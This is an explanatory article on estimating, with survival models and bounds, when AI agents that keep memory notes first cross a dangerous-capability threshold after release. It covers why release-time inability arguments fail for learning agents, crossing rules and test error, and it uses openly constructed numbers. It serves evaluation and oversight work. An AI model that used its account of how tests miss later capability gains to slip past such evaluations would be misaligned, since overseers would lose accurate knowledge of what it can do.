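# Estimating when AI agents with memory first cross a dangerous-capability threshold: survival models, censoring and bounds

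## Agents that remember, capability thresholds and the question of first crossing

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. Before release, developers test agents for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network or help someone make a biological weapon. The results help determine what safeguards the release needs. This works reasonably well as long as the system doesn't change after the test. But many agents now keep notes between tasks, and an agent with months of notes may be able to do things it couldn't do with an empty memory. It may therefore reach a dangerous level of capability some time after deployment, even though nobody has retrained the model.

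An agent's first crossing of a dangerous-capability threshold is an event with a date, and statisticians have long used survival analysis to study the time until such events. Medical researchers use it to study the time until a relapse, and engineers use it to study the time until a part breaks. No published study appears to have fitted a survival model to the first crossing by an agent with memory, so the worked examples here use constructed numbers.

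### How an agent changes while its weights stay fixed

Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn input text into output text. A memory system changes the input without changing the weights. When the agent finishes a task, the model is prompted to review the record of what it did and write down what may be useful later. A program saves these notes. At the start of a later task, the program searches the saved notes and adds whatever seems relevant to the context window, the text the model reads before it acts.

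The prompts in *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) show how simple a memory mechanism can be. After a successful task, the model is told to consider why it succeeded and then extract at most three memory items. Each has a title, a description of when to use it (or when not to), and one to three sentences of advice. The items must not include task-specific names or literal values, because they should help with similar tasks in future. A separate prompt covers failed tasks.

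A hypothetical coding agent maintains software for a small firm. Its first task is to fix a program that crashes on a certain image file. After some false starts, the agent finds the faulty line by cutting the file down to the smallest version that still causes the crash, and it saves a note describing the method. The note is no use for the second task, which concerns dates. The ninth task is a crash in an audio library. The memory system retrieves the note, and the agent finishes in a third of the steps. After 150 tasks, at three notes a task, the store may hold 450 notes. None of them is about attacking anything, but people who look for security flaws in other people's software also need to know how to find the cause of a crash. The agent may well do better on a test of that capability with the notes than without them.

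In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues give a similar case, also hypothetical, in which a coding system assists a security researcher and becomes fluent in exploit techniques as a side effect. They also list ways experience can make a system worse, such as by specialising it in one domain at the expense of others, so it would be wrong to assume that a longer memory always makes an agent more capable.

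Their paper sorts continual learning, in which systems keep adapting after release, into levels by where the adaptation occurs. At the in-context level (CL1), the system accumulates information within one session and loses it when the session ends. At the storage-based level (CL2), it writes to an external store it can consult in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. At the parameter-based level (CL3), experience changes the system's parameters. Real systems can combine the levels. The subject here is CL2, which includes chatbot memory, files of notes and skill libraries.

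The important feature of these agents is that they add to the store themselves. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reserve their main term for agents whose own actions and feedback update what they will later use, and treat a system that only looks things up in a static collection of documents as a neighbouring case. They describe the state of such an agent at step *t* as four things: model parameters, memory, tools and skills, and workflow. In a CL2 agent, the model parameters stay constant and the other three can change. They also distinguish proposing an update from deciding to keep it, and point out that a selection rule favouring locally successful updates provides evidence only that those updates are useful. A note that speeds up repairs, for example, can be kept without anyone checking what else it speeds up.

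### What a test at release describes

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the difficulty using an internal state, *z*, which includes whatever the system has retained. The system's response to an input *x* is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on both *x* and *z*. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the results of a test on Monday still apply on Friday. In a learning system, a release test samples behaviour at the starting value of *z*, which then changes differently in each copy because each encounters different users, tasks and tool outputs. The copies also influence what they encounter next, because users react to what an agent has done and the agent may choose its own next step.

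(Divergence is not inevitable. A developer can have all copies write to one central store, in which case they move together. The evaluator then has one history to worry about instead of thousands, but a dangerous change reaches every user at once.)

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every copy after every update when general-purpose systems adapt often and separately for each user. They ask instead how probable it is, over the distribution of typical input sequences, that a system develops an undesirable behavioural profile, meaning its capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). To answer this, they propose sandboxes in which evaluators put a system through long controlled histories and pause its learning at regular intervals to test it. Their position paper reports no such experiment. The question of first crossing is narrower because it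 concerns a single capability rather than the whole profile, and a stated amount of use rather than an open future.

A sceptic may object that developers already explore what a model could become, by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen material) and by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The paper replies that current practice leaves out information about the particular deployment. The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because a model that stays well below a threshold even after hard fine-tuning on relevant material probably will not cross it through ordinary note-taking. But such a test does not give the probability of crossing in ordinary use, and an agent's notes can contain information that was missing from the fine-tuning material, such as the layout of a particular network.

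The same paper argues that no amount of testing can show that a learning system will never end up in a bad region of its state space. The system may have several attractors, which are regions that draw in histories starting nearby. One history that ends in a bad region proves that the region exists, but even after a thousand benign histories, some rare sequence of inputs could still lead there. Sampled runs can still support an upper limit on how often this happens under stated conditions of use.

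### What counts as a dangerous capability

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. It defines the threshold as the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve AI developers' policies by the evaluation organisation METR, describes capability thresholds as levels at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

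Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) illustrates how much detail a usable threshold needs in its definition of dangerous capability for novel chemical and biological weapons. An AI system meets this threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model to do the whole job, from design to dissemination, for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain that "well-resourced" means something like having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and that the number of specialists is on the order of hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best models of 2023. The weapons covered are those with the potential for consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

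A crossing probability applies only to one dated version of one threshold, because the wording changes. Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May 2026 to fit the threat it had in mind more closely, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework.

A capability threshold needs a test, because nobody can directly observe whether an agent "functionally substitutes for a specialist". Developers do not always use test results to decide whether a threshold has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated the day before, the company had concluded, with acknowledged uncertainty,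 that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the filing concerns the company's research and the system card concerns a single model. But a crossing time, as used here, is the point in a particular agent's use when it reaches a particular score, so a judgement about future models does not provide one.

### The inability argument and the premise that fails

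A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The simplest kind is the inability argument, which holds that the system is acceptably safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Anthropic's policy allows for something close to this where sabotage by a misaligned AI system is merely plausible; a developer's case may then "rely heavily on capability limitations". The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) likewise begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it also includes claims about the models' behaviour and about mitigation.

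Written out, an inability argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm requires a certain capability at or above the threshold.
2. At the time of the test, the system's capability was below the threshold.
3. Throughout the deployment, the system's capability is what it was at the time of the test.
4. Therefore the system cannot cause the harm during the deployment.

Most disputes about such arguments concern premise 2 and whether the testers drew out everything the system could do. That premise has been getting harder to defend in some domains. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Even if premise 2 is true, premise 3 is false if the agent learns after the test, and the conclusion no longer follows.

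The conclusion may still be true, since the agent may learn a great deal about date formats and never come near the threshold. A weaker premise 3, "the system's capability stays below the threshold throughout the deployment", would be enough for the argument, but that claim is itself in doubt, and a release test alone does not establish it. Repeated runs can support the premise that the probability of the agent reaching the threshold within the planned deployment is at most *p*, in which case the conclusion becomes probabilistic too.

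The repair works only for a system that starts below the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because Astra already meets that threshold, it has no future first crossing to estimate for that capability, and the case for release has to rest on safeguards.

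### First crossing in symbols

A run is one agent that starts from a stated memory state and works through a stream of tasks. The evaluator periodically tests the agent's capability at points called checkpoints. Each test uses a frozen copy of the memory, called a snapshot, and writes nothing back, so that the agent does not learn from the test. The crossing is the first checkpoint at which the run meets the threshold under a rule fixed in advance, and *T* is the number of that checkpoint. If checkpoints come every 50 tasks and a run first meets the threshold after 150 tasks, then *T* = 3.

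The hazard is the probability of crossing in an interval, given no crossing before it:

*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*)

The condition after the bar restricts the hazard to runs that have not crossed before the interval begins, a smaller group than all the runs that started. A hazard of 3% in the third interval means that 3% of these remaining runs cross during that interval.

The survival function *S*(*t*) is the probability that a run has not crossed by checkpoint *t*. To get through checkpoint *t* a run must first get through checkpoint *t* − 1, and then avoid crossing in the next interval, which it does with probability 1 − *h*(*t*). So *S*(*t*) = *S*(*t* − 1) × (1 − *h*(*t*)). At the start *S*(0) = 1, because the agent was below the threshold at release. Repeating the step gives a product:

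*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

The probability of crossing by the end of a stated horizon *t* is 1 − *S*(*t*), where *S* is the survival function. Suppose the hazards in three successive intervals are 1%, 2% and 3%.

| Interval | Tasks | Hazard | Not yet crossed at the end | First crossing in this interval, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–50 | 1% | 99.00% | 1.00% |
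| 2 | 51–100 | 2% | 97.02% | 1.98% |
| 3 | 101–150 | 3% | 94.11% | 2.91% |

The survival function after 150 tasks is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941, so the crossing probability is 5.9%. Adding the hazards would give 6%, which is slightly too high because it applies the later hazards to runs that have already crossed. The error is small when the hazards are small, but with three hazards of 30% the sum is 90%, while the correct probability is 66%.

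The evaluator has to estimate these hazards from a limited number of runs, some of which stop before any crossing (the problem of censoring), and can't get them from a curve of average test scores. The useful result is therefore a bound that allows for chance, and the skill to learn is how to produce or check claims of the form "at most *p* of such agents cross within *H* tasks, with 95% confidence".

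Each part of that sentence can introduce a separate error. "Such agents" means agents with the same model, memory program, tools and kind of tasks, and if any of these changes, the runs may no longer apply. *H* is the amount of use, measured in tasks, so a claim for 150 tasks doesn't cover the 151st. "95% confidence" describes the method. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times with fresh runs, the bound would be at least as high as the true crossing probability in at least 95% of the repetitions. *p* is the share of agents that cross, so at a crossing probability of 5.9%, a developer who deploys 10,000 separate copies for 150 tasks each should expect about 590 of them to cross.

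## Why an average growth curve does not give the crossing probability

Averaging the scores of a set of test runs at each checkpoint and drawing a line through the averages shows how the average score grows, but the safety question is how many runs cross the threshold. Some runs can cross even if the line is still far below the threshold at the end of the planned deployment, so a low average does not show that the agent is safe.

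A simple growth model gives each run its own straight line:

score = intercept + slope × time

Fitting the model gives estimates of the average slope and of how much the slopes differ between runs. The intercept and the average slope determine the mean curve.

In a constructed example, an evaluator tests 100 runs of the same agent at 20 checkpoints, with the threshold set at a score of 60. Every run starts at 30 and rises in a straight line. The slopes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 point per checkpoint and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 0.5. At checkpoint 20, the scores have a mean of 50 and an SD of 20 × 0.5 = 10. The mean of 100 runs therefore has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 and a 95% interval of 48 to 52, which is well below the threshold.

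Yet a run with a slope of 1.5 has already reached 60. That slope is one SD above the mean, and 15.9% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so about 16 of the 100 runs have crossed. With 10,000 runs, the interval for the mean would shrink to between 49.8 and 50.2, but about 15.9% of runs would still have crossed. The interval measures uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual runs. About 95% of individual runs fall between roughly 30 and 70, a range that includes the threshold.

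The table adds a second constructed agent with the same mean curve but half the spread in slopes.

| Checkpoint | Mean score | Crossed, slope SD 0.5 | Crossed, slope SD 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 15 | 45 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 50 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 25 | 55 | 34.5% | 21.2% |
| 30 | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 70 | 69.1% | 84.1% |

At checkpoint 20 the two agents have the same average score, but the more variable one is seven times as likely to have crossed the threshold. Their average score reaches the threshold at checkpoint 30, when half of each agent's runs have crossed. After that, the more variable agent is less likely to have crossed, because more of its runs are slow.

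### Scores that go up and down

In this example, early crossings come only from the spread between runs, because each run follows a straight line and never falls. A real agent's capability can fall as well as rise. A new note may push a better one out of the context window, or a clean-up of the memory store may delete something useful. A run that reaches 60 at checkpoint 12 and falls to 55 by checkpoint 20 has still crossed, because the agent had the dangerous capability for a while, but its score at checkpoint 20 would place it below the threshold. Some of this movement will be test error, which the crossing rule has to allow for. With many checkpoints, a run's highest score so far can be well above its latest one.

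*Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews models in which an event happens when a randomly moving quantity first reaches a boundary. In one example, Lancaster's model of an industrial strike, the quantity is the distance between the positions of management and labour, and the strike ends when that distance reaches zero. For an agent, the quantity is the distance between its score and the threshold.

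The strike model uses a Wiener process, a random path that drifts at a constant average rate while independent random changes push it up and down. Let ν be the drift (the average gain per checkpoint), σ the volatility (the SD of the change over one checkpoint) and *d* the starting distance to the threshold. The probability of crossing by time *t* is then

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = Φ((ν*t* − *d*)/(σ√*t*)) + exp(2ν*d*/σ²) × Φ(−(*d* + ν*t*)/(σ√*t*))

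where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Lee and Whitmore write the formula for a quantity that falls to zero, so the sign of the drift is reversed here.

The first term is the probability that the score is above the threshold at time *t*. The second is the probability that it reached the threshold earlier and has since fallen back. Without drift, the two terms are equal, because a path that has just touched the threshold is as likely to finish below it as above it. The crossing probability is then twice the estimate from scores at time *t* alone. Upward drift makes falling back less likely, which shrinks the second term relative to the first.

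Suppose ν = 1, *d* = 30 and σ² = 5. At checkpoint 20 the scores have a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, as in the straight-line example. The first term is again 15.9% and the second adds 4.7%, for a crossing probability of 20.5% after rounding. The formula counts a crossing at any moment, however brief. An evaluator who tests only at the 20 checkpoints misses some of these crossings, so the probability of observing one is about 18%.

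A run can cross the threshold even when the average score is falling. If the score drifts down by 0.1 per checkpoint and σ² is still 5, the probability that a run ever crosses is exp(2ν*d*/σ²), or 30%. That figure assumes unlimited time and an unbounded score, so it doesn't apply exactly to a test scored from 0 to 100. Lee and Whitmore also describe the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which tends to return to a fixed level and may be more suitable for an agent whose memory has a size limit.

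### Scores that jump

Capability can also change suddenly. In another constructed example, every run scores 30 until the agent saves one decisive note, and 70 from then on. The probability of saving that note is 2% in each interval. By checkpoint 20, 33% of runs have crossed and the mean score is 43, though no run has scored 43. The mean is lower than in the first example, yet twice as many runs have crossed. The mean rises smoothly and doesn't reach 60 until checkpoint 69, when three-quarters of the runs have crossed.

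Psychologists know this problem from averaged learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains that people may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so their average performance appears to rise gradually. It also cites Estes's warning that infinitely many different sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 curves from people practising cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements. Several connected curves described an individual's progress better than a single smooth one, even after allowing for the extra complexity. At the switch from one curve to the next, performance fell briefly and then typically rose above its earlier level.

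When the same language model is trained repeatedly from different random starting points, its scores can split into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the final layers of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at random in 80 different ways and trained each version further. When multiple-choice material made up 10% of the training data, one group scored near zero because it hadn't learned the answer format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With 5%, most versions scored near zero, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around the guessing level or better. The two groups also appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule alone had not created them.

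Zhao and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to add long numbers, using hundreds of random starting points. As size increased, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly while the most common result jumped. These experiments concern training and model size, so they can't show how often an agent's notes make its performance jump, but they make it risky to assume that scores from different runs will form a single bell curve.

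### Turning a growth model into a crossing model

A growth model can give a crossing probability if the analyst keeps the spread. Engineers face the same problem with parts that wear out gradually. Meeker, Escobar and Lu (1999), in *Accelerated Degradation Tests*, treat a part as failed when a measurement of its condition reaches a fixed level. Applied to an agent, their method has three steps:

1. Choose the shape of the growth curve and decide which of its parameters differ between runs.
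2. Use all the scores to estimate the average of those parameters and how they vary.
3. Calculate what share of the resulting curves reach the threshold by time *t*.

For straight lines that start at 30, a run crosses by time *t* if its slope is at least 30/*t*. If the slopes are normal with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the crossing probability is

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = 1 − Φ((30/*t* − μ)/*s*)

The percentages in the table come from this formula. A normal distribution allows some slopes to be negative, so a few runs get steadily worse and never cross. An analyst who thinks this is impossible can use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the slope is normal and the slope is always positive. Meeker and colleagues show that the crossing times are then lognormal too.

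More complicated curves require simulation. The analyst generates thousands of runs from the fitted model and counts how many have crossed the threshold by time *t*. The simulated runs can include fluctuations and jumps, provided the program checks for the first crossing and not just the final score. To allow for the limited number of real runs, the analyst also simulates data sets of the original size and refits the model to each. The variation in the resulting crossing probabilities gives a confidence interval.

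That interval can be very wide. Meeker and colleagues analysed data simulated to resemble a confidential experiment, in which 34 electronic devices were tested at high temperatures. Engineers wanted to use about six months of testing to estimate what share would fail within 15 years at a normal operating temperature. The estimate was 14%, with a 90% interval from 0.5% to 64%. Meeker and colleagues attribute the width to the small number of devices tested at the lowest test temperature and the large extrapolation from there to normal use. The interval does not include uncertainty about the model's basic form.

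The analyst can also fit the Wiener model directly to the crossing times. A run that crossed contributes the probability density of crossing at the time it did, and a run that stopped before crossing contributes the probability of not having crossed by then. The analyst then looks for the parameter values that make all the results together most probable. Lee and Whitmore warn that the effects of starting distance and drift can be hard to separate with crossing times alone, because the average crossing time depends on the ratio of the two. An agent that starts near the threshold and improves slowly can look much like one that starts far away and improves quickly, though repeated scores help tell them apart.

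Lee and Whitmore suggest checking the fitted survival curve against a Kaplan–Meier curve, which is estimated from the event times without any assumption about growth. They also advise measuring time in units that track the underlying process, such as mileage for a car. For an agent with memory, tasks completed or notes saved will usually be a better measure than days since release.

### What a record of crossings leaves out

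An evaluator could avoid the many assumptions of a growth model by recording only whether each run crossed the threshold, but this would discard information about how close the runs came. Suppose that 20 runs all finish below a threshold of 60. The best score might be 38, or four of the runs might finish between 55 and 59. The record would show no crossings in 20 runs in either case, although anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent would want to know which had happened.

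*A comparison of degradation and failure-time analysis methods* (Lu, Meeker and Escobar, 1996) found that analysing repeated measurements was more precise than analysing failure times alone, except in extreme cases, although measurement error reduced the advantage. The comparison uses a simple growth model, so it describes the gain when that model is right.

Calculating the crossing probability from the mean and SD of the slopes can be much more precise than counting the crossings. In the first constructed example, the calculation at checkpoint 20 is as precise as a count based on 1.5 times as many runs. The factor is 2.5 at checkpoint 15 and almost 200 at checkpoint 10.

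The probability of crossing by checkpoint 10 depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, the far end of the distribution where the fastest runs lie. Only a run with a slope of at least 3 can cross that early. The probability is 0.003% if slopes are normal and 0.5%, more than 160 times as high, if they are lognormal with the same mean and SD. If a developer deployed 10,000 separate copies, the expected number of crossings by checkpoint 10 would be less than one under the normal model and about 52 under the lognormal. The choice of model matters much less at checkpoint 20, where the probability is 15.9% under the normal model and 13.7% under the lognormal.

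An evaluator with 100 runs could probably tell these two distributions apart, because the lognormal one is visibly lopsided. A small group of fast learners is harder to detect. If 1% of runs have a slope of 3 or more and the rest follow the normal distribution, a sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no fast learners. The fitted normal model would then put the crossing probability at checkpoint 10 near 0.003%, when it is actually about 1%. Without the fitted model, observing no crossings in 100 runs would not support such a low figure.

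Near-misses still matter even when the model can't turn them into a reliable probability. Four runs scoring between 55 and 59 are a good reason to continue those runs and test them more often. They also undermine any claim that the safety margin is wide.

### When to use a joint model

Sometimes the test that defines the threshold is too expensive to repeat often. It might take experts several days, while a cheaper test of related skills takes an hour. A joint model uses the cheap scores and the crossings together. *Pattern Mixture Sensitivity Analyses via Multiple Imputations for Non‐Ignorable Dropout* sets out such a model for people's memory scores and their risk of dementia. In simplified form, for run *i*, it is

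*y*ᵢ(*t*) = *m*ᵢ(*t*) + error

*h*ᵢ(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(α*m*ᵢ(*t*))

Here *y* is the measured cheap score and *m* is its true value, which follows a growth curve with different parameters for each run. The hazard *h* is a rate in continuous time, *h*₀ is a baseline hazard shared by all runs, and α links the true score to the hazard. If α is 0.1, a run whose true cheap score is 10 points higher has 2.7 times the hazard. The link can also use the slope of the score or the run-specific effects, as *Investigation of 2‐stage meta‐analysis methods for joint longitudinal and time‐to‐event data* explains.

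An older approach fits the growth model first and then puts its predicted scores into a separate survival model. This treats the predictions as known values, and the growth model ignores why some runs stopped early. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Survival Data* notes that joint models allow for both measurement error and informative dropout, which occurs when the runs that stop early differ systematically from those that continue. For example, if evaluators shut down the fastest-improving runs, the remaining scores will make growth look too slow. *Bayesian joint modelling of longitudinal and time to event data* (Alsefri, Sudell and colleagues, 2020), a review of 89 articles on these methods, also credits joint models with less biased estimates and more efficient use of data.

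A joint model of this kind is poorly suited to cases where the repeatedly measured score itself defines the crossing. A run crosses exactly when its score reaches 60, so there is no gradual relationship between score and hazard to estimate. A first-passage model such as the Wiener process is more suitable.

For a claim about the period the runs covered, the main estimate should normally come from the observed crossings, especially if scores jump or a few runs improve much faster than the rest. A growth model is most useful when scores change smoothly and few or no runs cross. An analyst who uses one should repeat the calculation with several plausible slope distributions. If the answer changes from 0.003% to 0.5%, a safety case can't rely on the lower figure.

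Growth models are also useful for monitoring a single deployed copy, because its past scores help predict its next ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose monitors, trained on histories from controlled tests, that could forecast whether a capability will exceed a threshold. They want the forecasts to include calibrated uncertainty, so that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. If a forecast says only that the copy will score 50 next month, the probability that it reaches 60 could be 2% or 16%, depending on how uncertain the forecast is.

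## Defining the crossing and designing the runs

An evaluator needs a rule for what counts as a crossing, and small differences between rules matter. When the test is short and the agent stays well below the threshold, one plausible rule falsely records a crossing in 43% of runs and another in 3%. The runs must also resemble the planned deployment and be independent enough to count separately.

### From a threshold to a pass mark

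Experts can judge once per release whether a model meets a threshold described in words, as Anthropic did when it treated Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons but not to novel ones. A study with 60 runs and ten checkpoints per run would need 600 such judgments, and experts would struggle to apply the same standard to all of them. The evaluator therefore needs a test with a fixed pass mark, and an argument that an agent below the mark is also below the threshold.

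That argument fails if the test is harder than the harmful task, because an agent could then be dangerous and still fail. It also fails if the agent can do the task but declines. *When Does Memory Help?*, a 2026 evaluation of agents with long-term memory, describes agents that recalled a stored value correctly but refused to act on it because they couldn't establish that anyone had authorised it. It treats such refusals as a separate thing to measure, since success rates don't distinguish them from failures of memory. In a test of dangerous capability, an evaluator who scores refusals as failures will wrongly count cautious agents as unable to do the task.

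The pass mark should also reflect how many tries a misuser would get. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt (pass@1), the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@*k*), and the probability that all *k* succeed. For an agent with a 50% chance on each of ten independent attempts, these figures are 50%, 99.9% and 0.1%. Someone trying to break into a network can keep going until something works, so one success in ten may be enough to count as dangerous. A plan with many steps that must each work the first time requires much greater reliability.

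The examples here assume that reliability matters, so the threshold is a true success rate of 80%, meaning the rate an agent would achieve over unlimited attempts. In the test, an agent makes ten attempts and passes if at least eight succeed.

### Choosing the clock

Researchers can measure time to crossing in tasks, tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), stored items or days. Published studies of agents with memory use different units. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, count sessions. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, count interactions for office assistants and tokens of stored memory for agents that work on a developer's computer.

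Days are a poor time scale because they treat heavy and light users alike. In a month, a customer who sets two tasks a day reaches 60, while one who sets 50 a day reaches 1,500. The number of stored items is closer to the supposed cause of the crossing, but it falls whenever the memory program merges or deletes notes, and a time scale shouldn't decrease. Counting all the items ever written solves that problem, though few customers could say how many items a year of use will produce.

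Tasks are usually the best compromise, because a developer can estimate how many a deployment will involve. But a spelling correction counts as much as a two-day investigation, so if test tasks are shorter than deployment tasks, 500 of them may represent only 200 real ones. Tokens adjust for length, so it makes sense to record them too, along with memory items written and the date. An analyst can then check whether the conclusion depends on the choice of clock.

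### What the agent knows at time zero

Runs should start from the memory the agent will have when deployment begins. For a new product that may be an empty store, but some agents come with a library of skills, and some customers will bring notes from an earlier agent. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that accumulated memory transfers across models, so a customer who upgrades the model and keeps the notes also keeps what the old model learned, and the new model may be better at using it.

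Replacing the model can also destroy knowledge. Partway through some runs, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintains the memory, and they compared each run with a paired run that kept the old model. The new model lost facts the memory had held, although retrieval-based stores were almost unaffected. An evaluator can't assume either effect for a particular product, so if the developer expects to change models during the deployment, some runs should include the change.

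Customers' memory stores also differ, so a study of pre-filled agents needs several starting memories. If every run begins with the same 300 notes, the results describe agents that start with those notes, and another customer's notes may produce different results.

### First or sustained crossing

A run that falls back below the threshold after crossing it still counts as having crossed, but the evaluator has to decide whether to record how long the capability lasted. Such reversals may be common. In more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions, Zhu and colleagues found that agents became less accurate overall at answering questions about earlier sessions, although their benchmark measures recall rather than dangerous skills. A single overall score can hide such changes. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) reports that memory systems with similar total scores had very different histories, some of them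 unstable.

Neurologists have the same difficulty with multiple sclerosis, in which disability often rises and then partly recedes. They commonly count a patient as having progressed only if the disability score stays up for several months. *Assessment of Definitions of Sustained Disease Progression in Relapsing-Remitting Multiple Sclerosis* (Healy, Engler and colleagues, 2013) tested several such definitions on 929 patients, most of whom had a visit every six months. Between 15.8% and 42.2% of patients had a rise on the main disability scale that lasted for two consecutive visits, depending on the size of rise required. In about half of these patients, the score later fell back. Requiring the rise to last until a third visit made little difference, and neither relapses nor a change of doctor explained the reversals.

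*Measuring Treatment Response in Progressive Multiple Sclerosis* warns that progression confirmed at three to six months may overstate permanent disability by up to 30%.

The first crossing is the right event for a safety bound because even a brief spell of dangerous capability matters, partly because anyone with access to the memory store could copy it when the capability is at its peak. Sustained crossing, which is closer to the permanent disability that doctors want to know about, is worth recording as a second outcome, especially if the developer plans to control the risk by regularly clearing the memory.

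The evaluator still has to rule out lucky passes. If a neurologist repeats an examination after six months and the patient scores better, the neurologist can't tell whether the first score was wrong or the patient recovered. With an agent, the evaluator can retest the same snapshot immediately, using fresh attempts and no intervening tasks. If the snapshot passes again, the crossing counts and is dated to the first pass.

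An immediate retest can also confirm a crossing first seen at the last checkpoint. *The relationship between ethnicity and multiple sclerosis characteristics in the United Kingdom* required a follow-up score at least three months after a rise, and classified patients without one as not having progressed. A study of agents that used the same rule would miss every crossing first seen at the last checkpoint, because there would be no later score to confirm it.

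### How often the test is wrong

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% and never changes. Ten attempts can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways, of which 45 contain exactly eight successes, ten contain nine and one contains ten. The agent therefore passes by luck with probability 56/1,024, or 5.5%. Over ten independent checkpoints, the probability of at least one false pass is

1 − (1 − 0.0547)¹⁰ = 43%

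With a second test after each pass, the probability of passing both is 0.0547², or 0.3%. Over ten checkpoints, the total is 3%. But a capable agent also has to pass twice. An agent with a true success rate of 80% passes a single test 68% of the time, and two in a row only 46% of the time.

More attempts can reduce both kinds of error, as the last row of this table shows.

| Rule at each checkpoint | False pass, agent at 50% | Any false crossing in 10 checkpoints | Detection, agent at 80% |
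|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 43% | 68% |
| 8 of 10, then 8 of 10 again | 0.3% | 3% | 46% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 6% | 63% |
| 28 of 40 | 0.8% | 8% | 96% |

The lower pass mark is what improves detection. A mark set at the threshold misses many agents that are exactly at the threshold, however long the test. A mark of 32 out of 40, for example, detects only 59% of them. A mark of 28 allows for some chance failures, and the extra attempts keep agents with a 50% success rate from passing. It also passes more than half of agents with a 70% success rate, so evaluators who use it must accept that some recorded crossings will come from agents somewhat below the threshold. Retesting takes far fewer attempts, because an agent with a 50% success rate needs the second test at only about one in 18 checkpoints.

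A missed crossing matters less if the agent keeps the capability, because the next checkpoint can still detect it. An agent that stays at 80% has an 84% chance of a confirmed pass within three checkpoints under the double rule, and 97% under the single rule. The double rule mostly records crossings late, but it can miss them altogether if they are brief or happen near the end of the run.

Missed crossings make a safety claim too optimistic because they lower the estimated crossing probability, whereas false crossings raise it. When choosing a rule for a safety bound, an evaluator should therefore first decide how many missed crossings are acceptable, then add attempts until false passes are rare enough for the result to be useful. False passes also quickly become rarer as the agent gets weaker. At a true success rate of 30%, a rule requiring 8 successes out of 10 on a single test produces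 a false crossing in only 1.6% of ten-checkpoint runs.

An analyst can also correct for test error afterwards. Gu, Ma and Balasubramanian (2015), in *Semiparametric time to event models in the presence of error-prone, self-reported outcomes*, worked out how to do this for women who reported each year whether a doctor had diagnosed them with diabetes. The method uses the test's sensitivity (the probability of a positive result when the event has happened) and its specificity (the probability of a negative result when it hasn't). For each interval *j* in which a crossing could have occurred, including "never during the run", the analyst calculates how probable the observed passes and fails would be. The probability of the whole record is

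Σⱼ θⱼ × P(result 1 | *j*) × P(result 2 | *j*) × …

where θⱼ is the probability of crossing in interval *j*. The analyst then finds the values of θ that make the records of all the runs together most probable.

Suppose a run fails its first checkpoint, passes the second and fails the next two. With the single test, a pass is 12 times as likely from an agent at 80% as from one at 50%, while a fail is about a third as likely. The two later fails cancel most of the evidence from the pass, so the four results are only 1.4 times as likely under a lasting crossing at the second checkpoint as under no crossing, and the pass was probably luck if crossings are rare.

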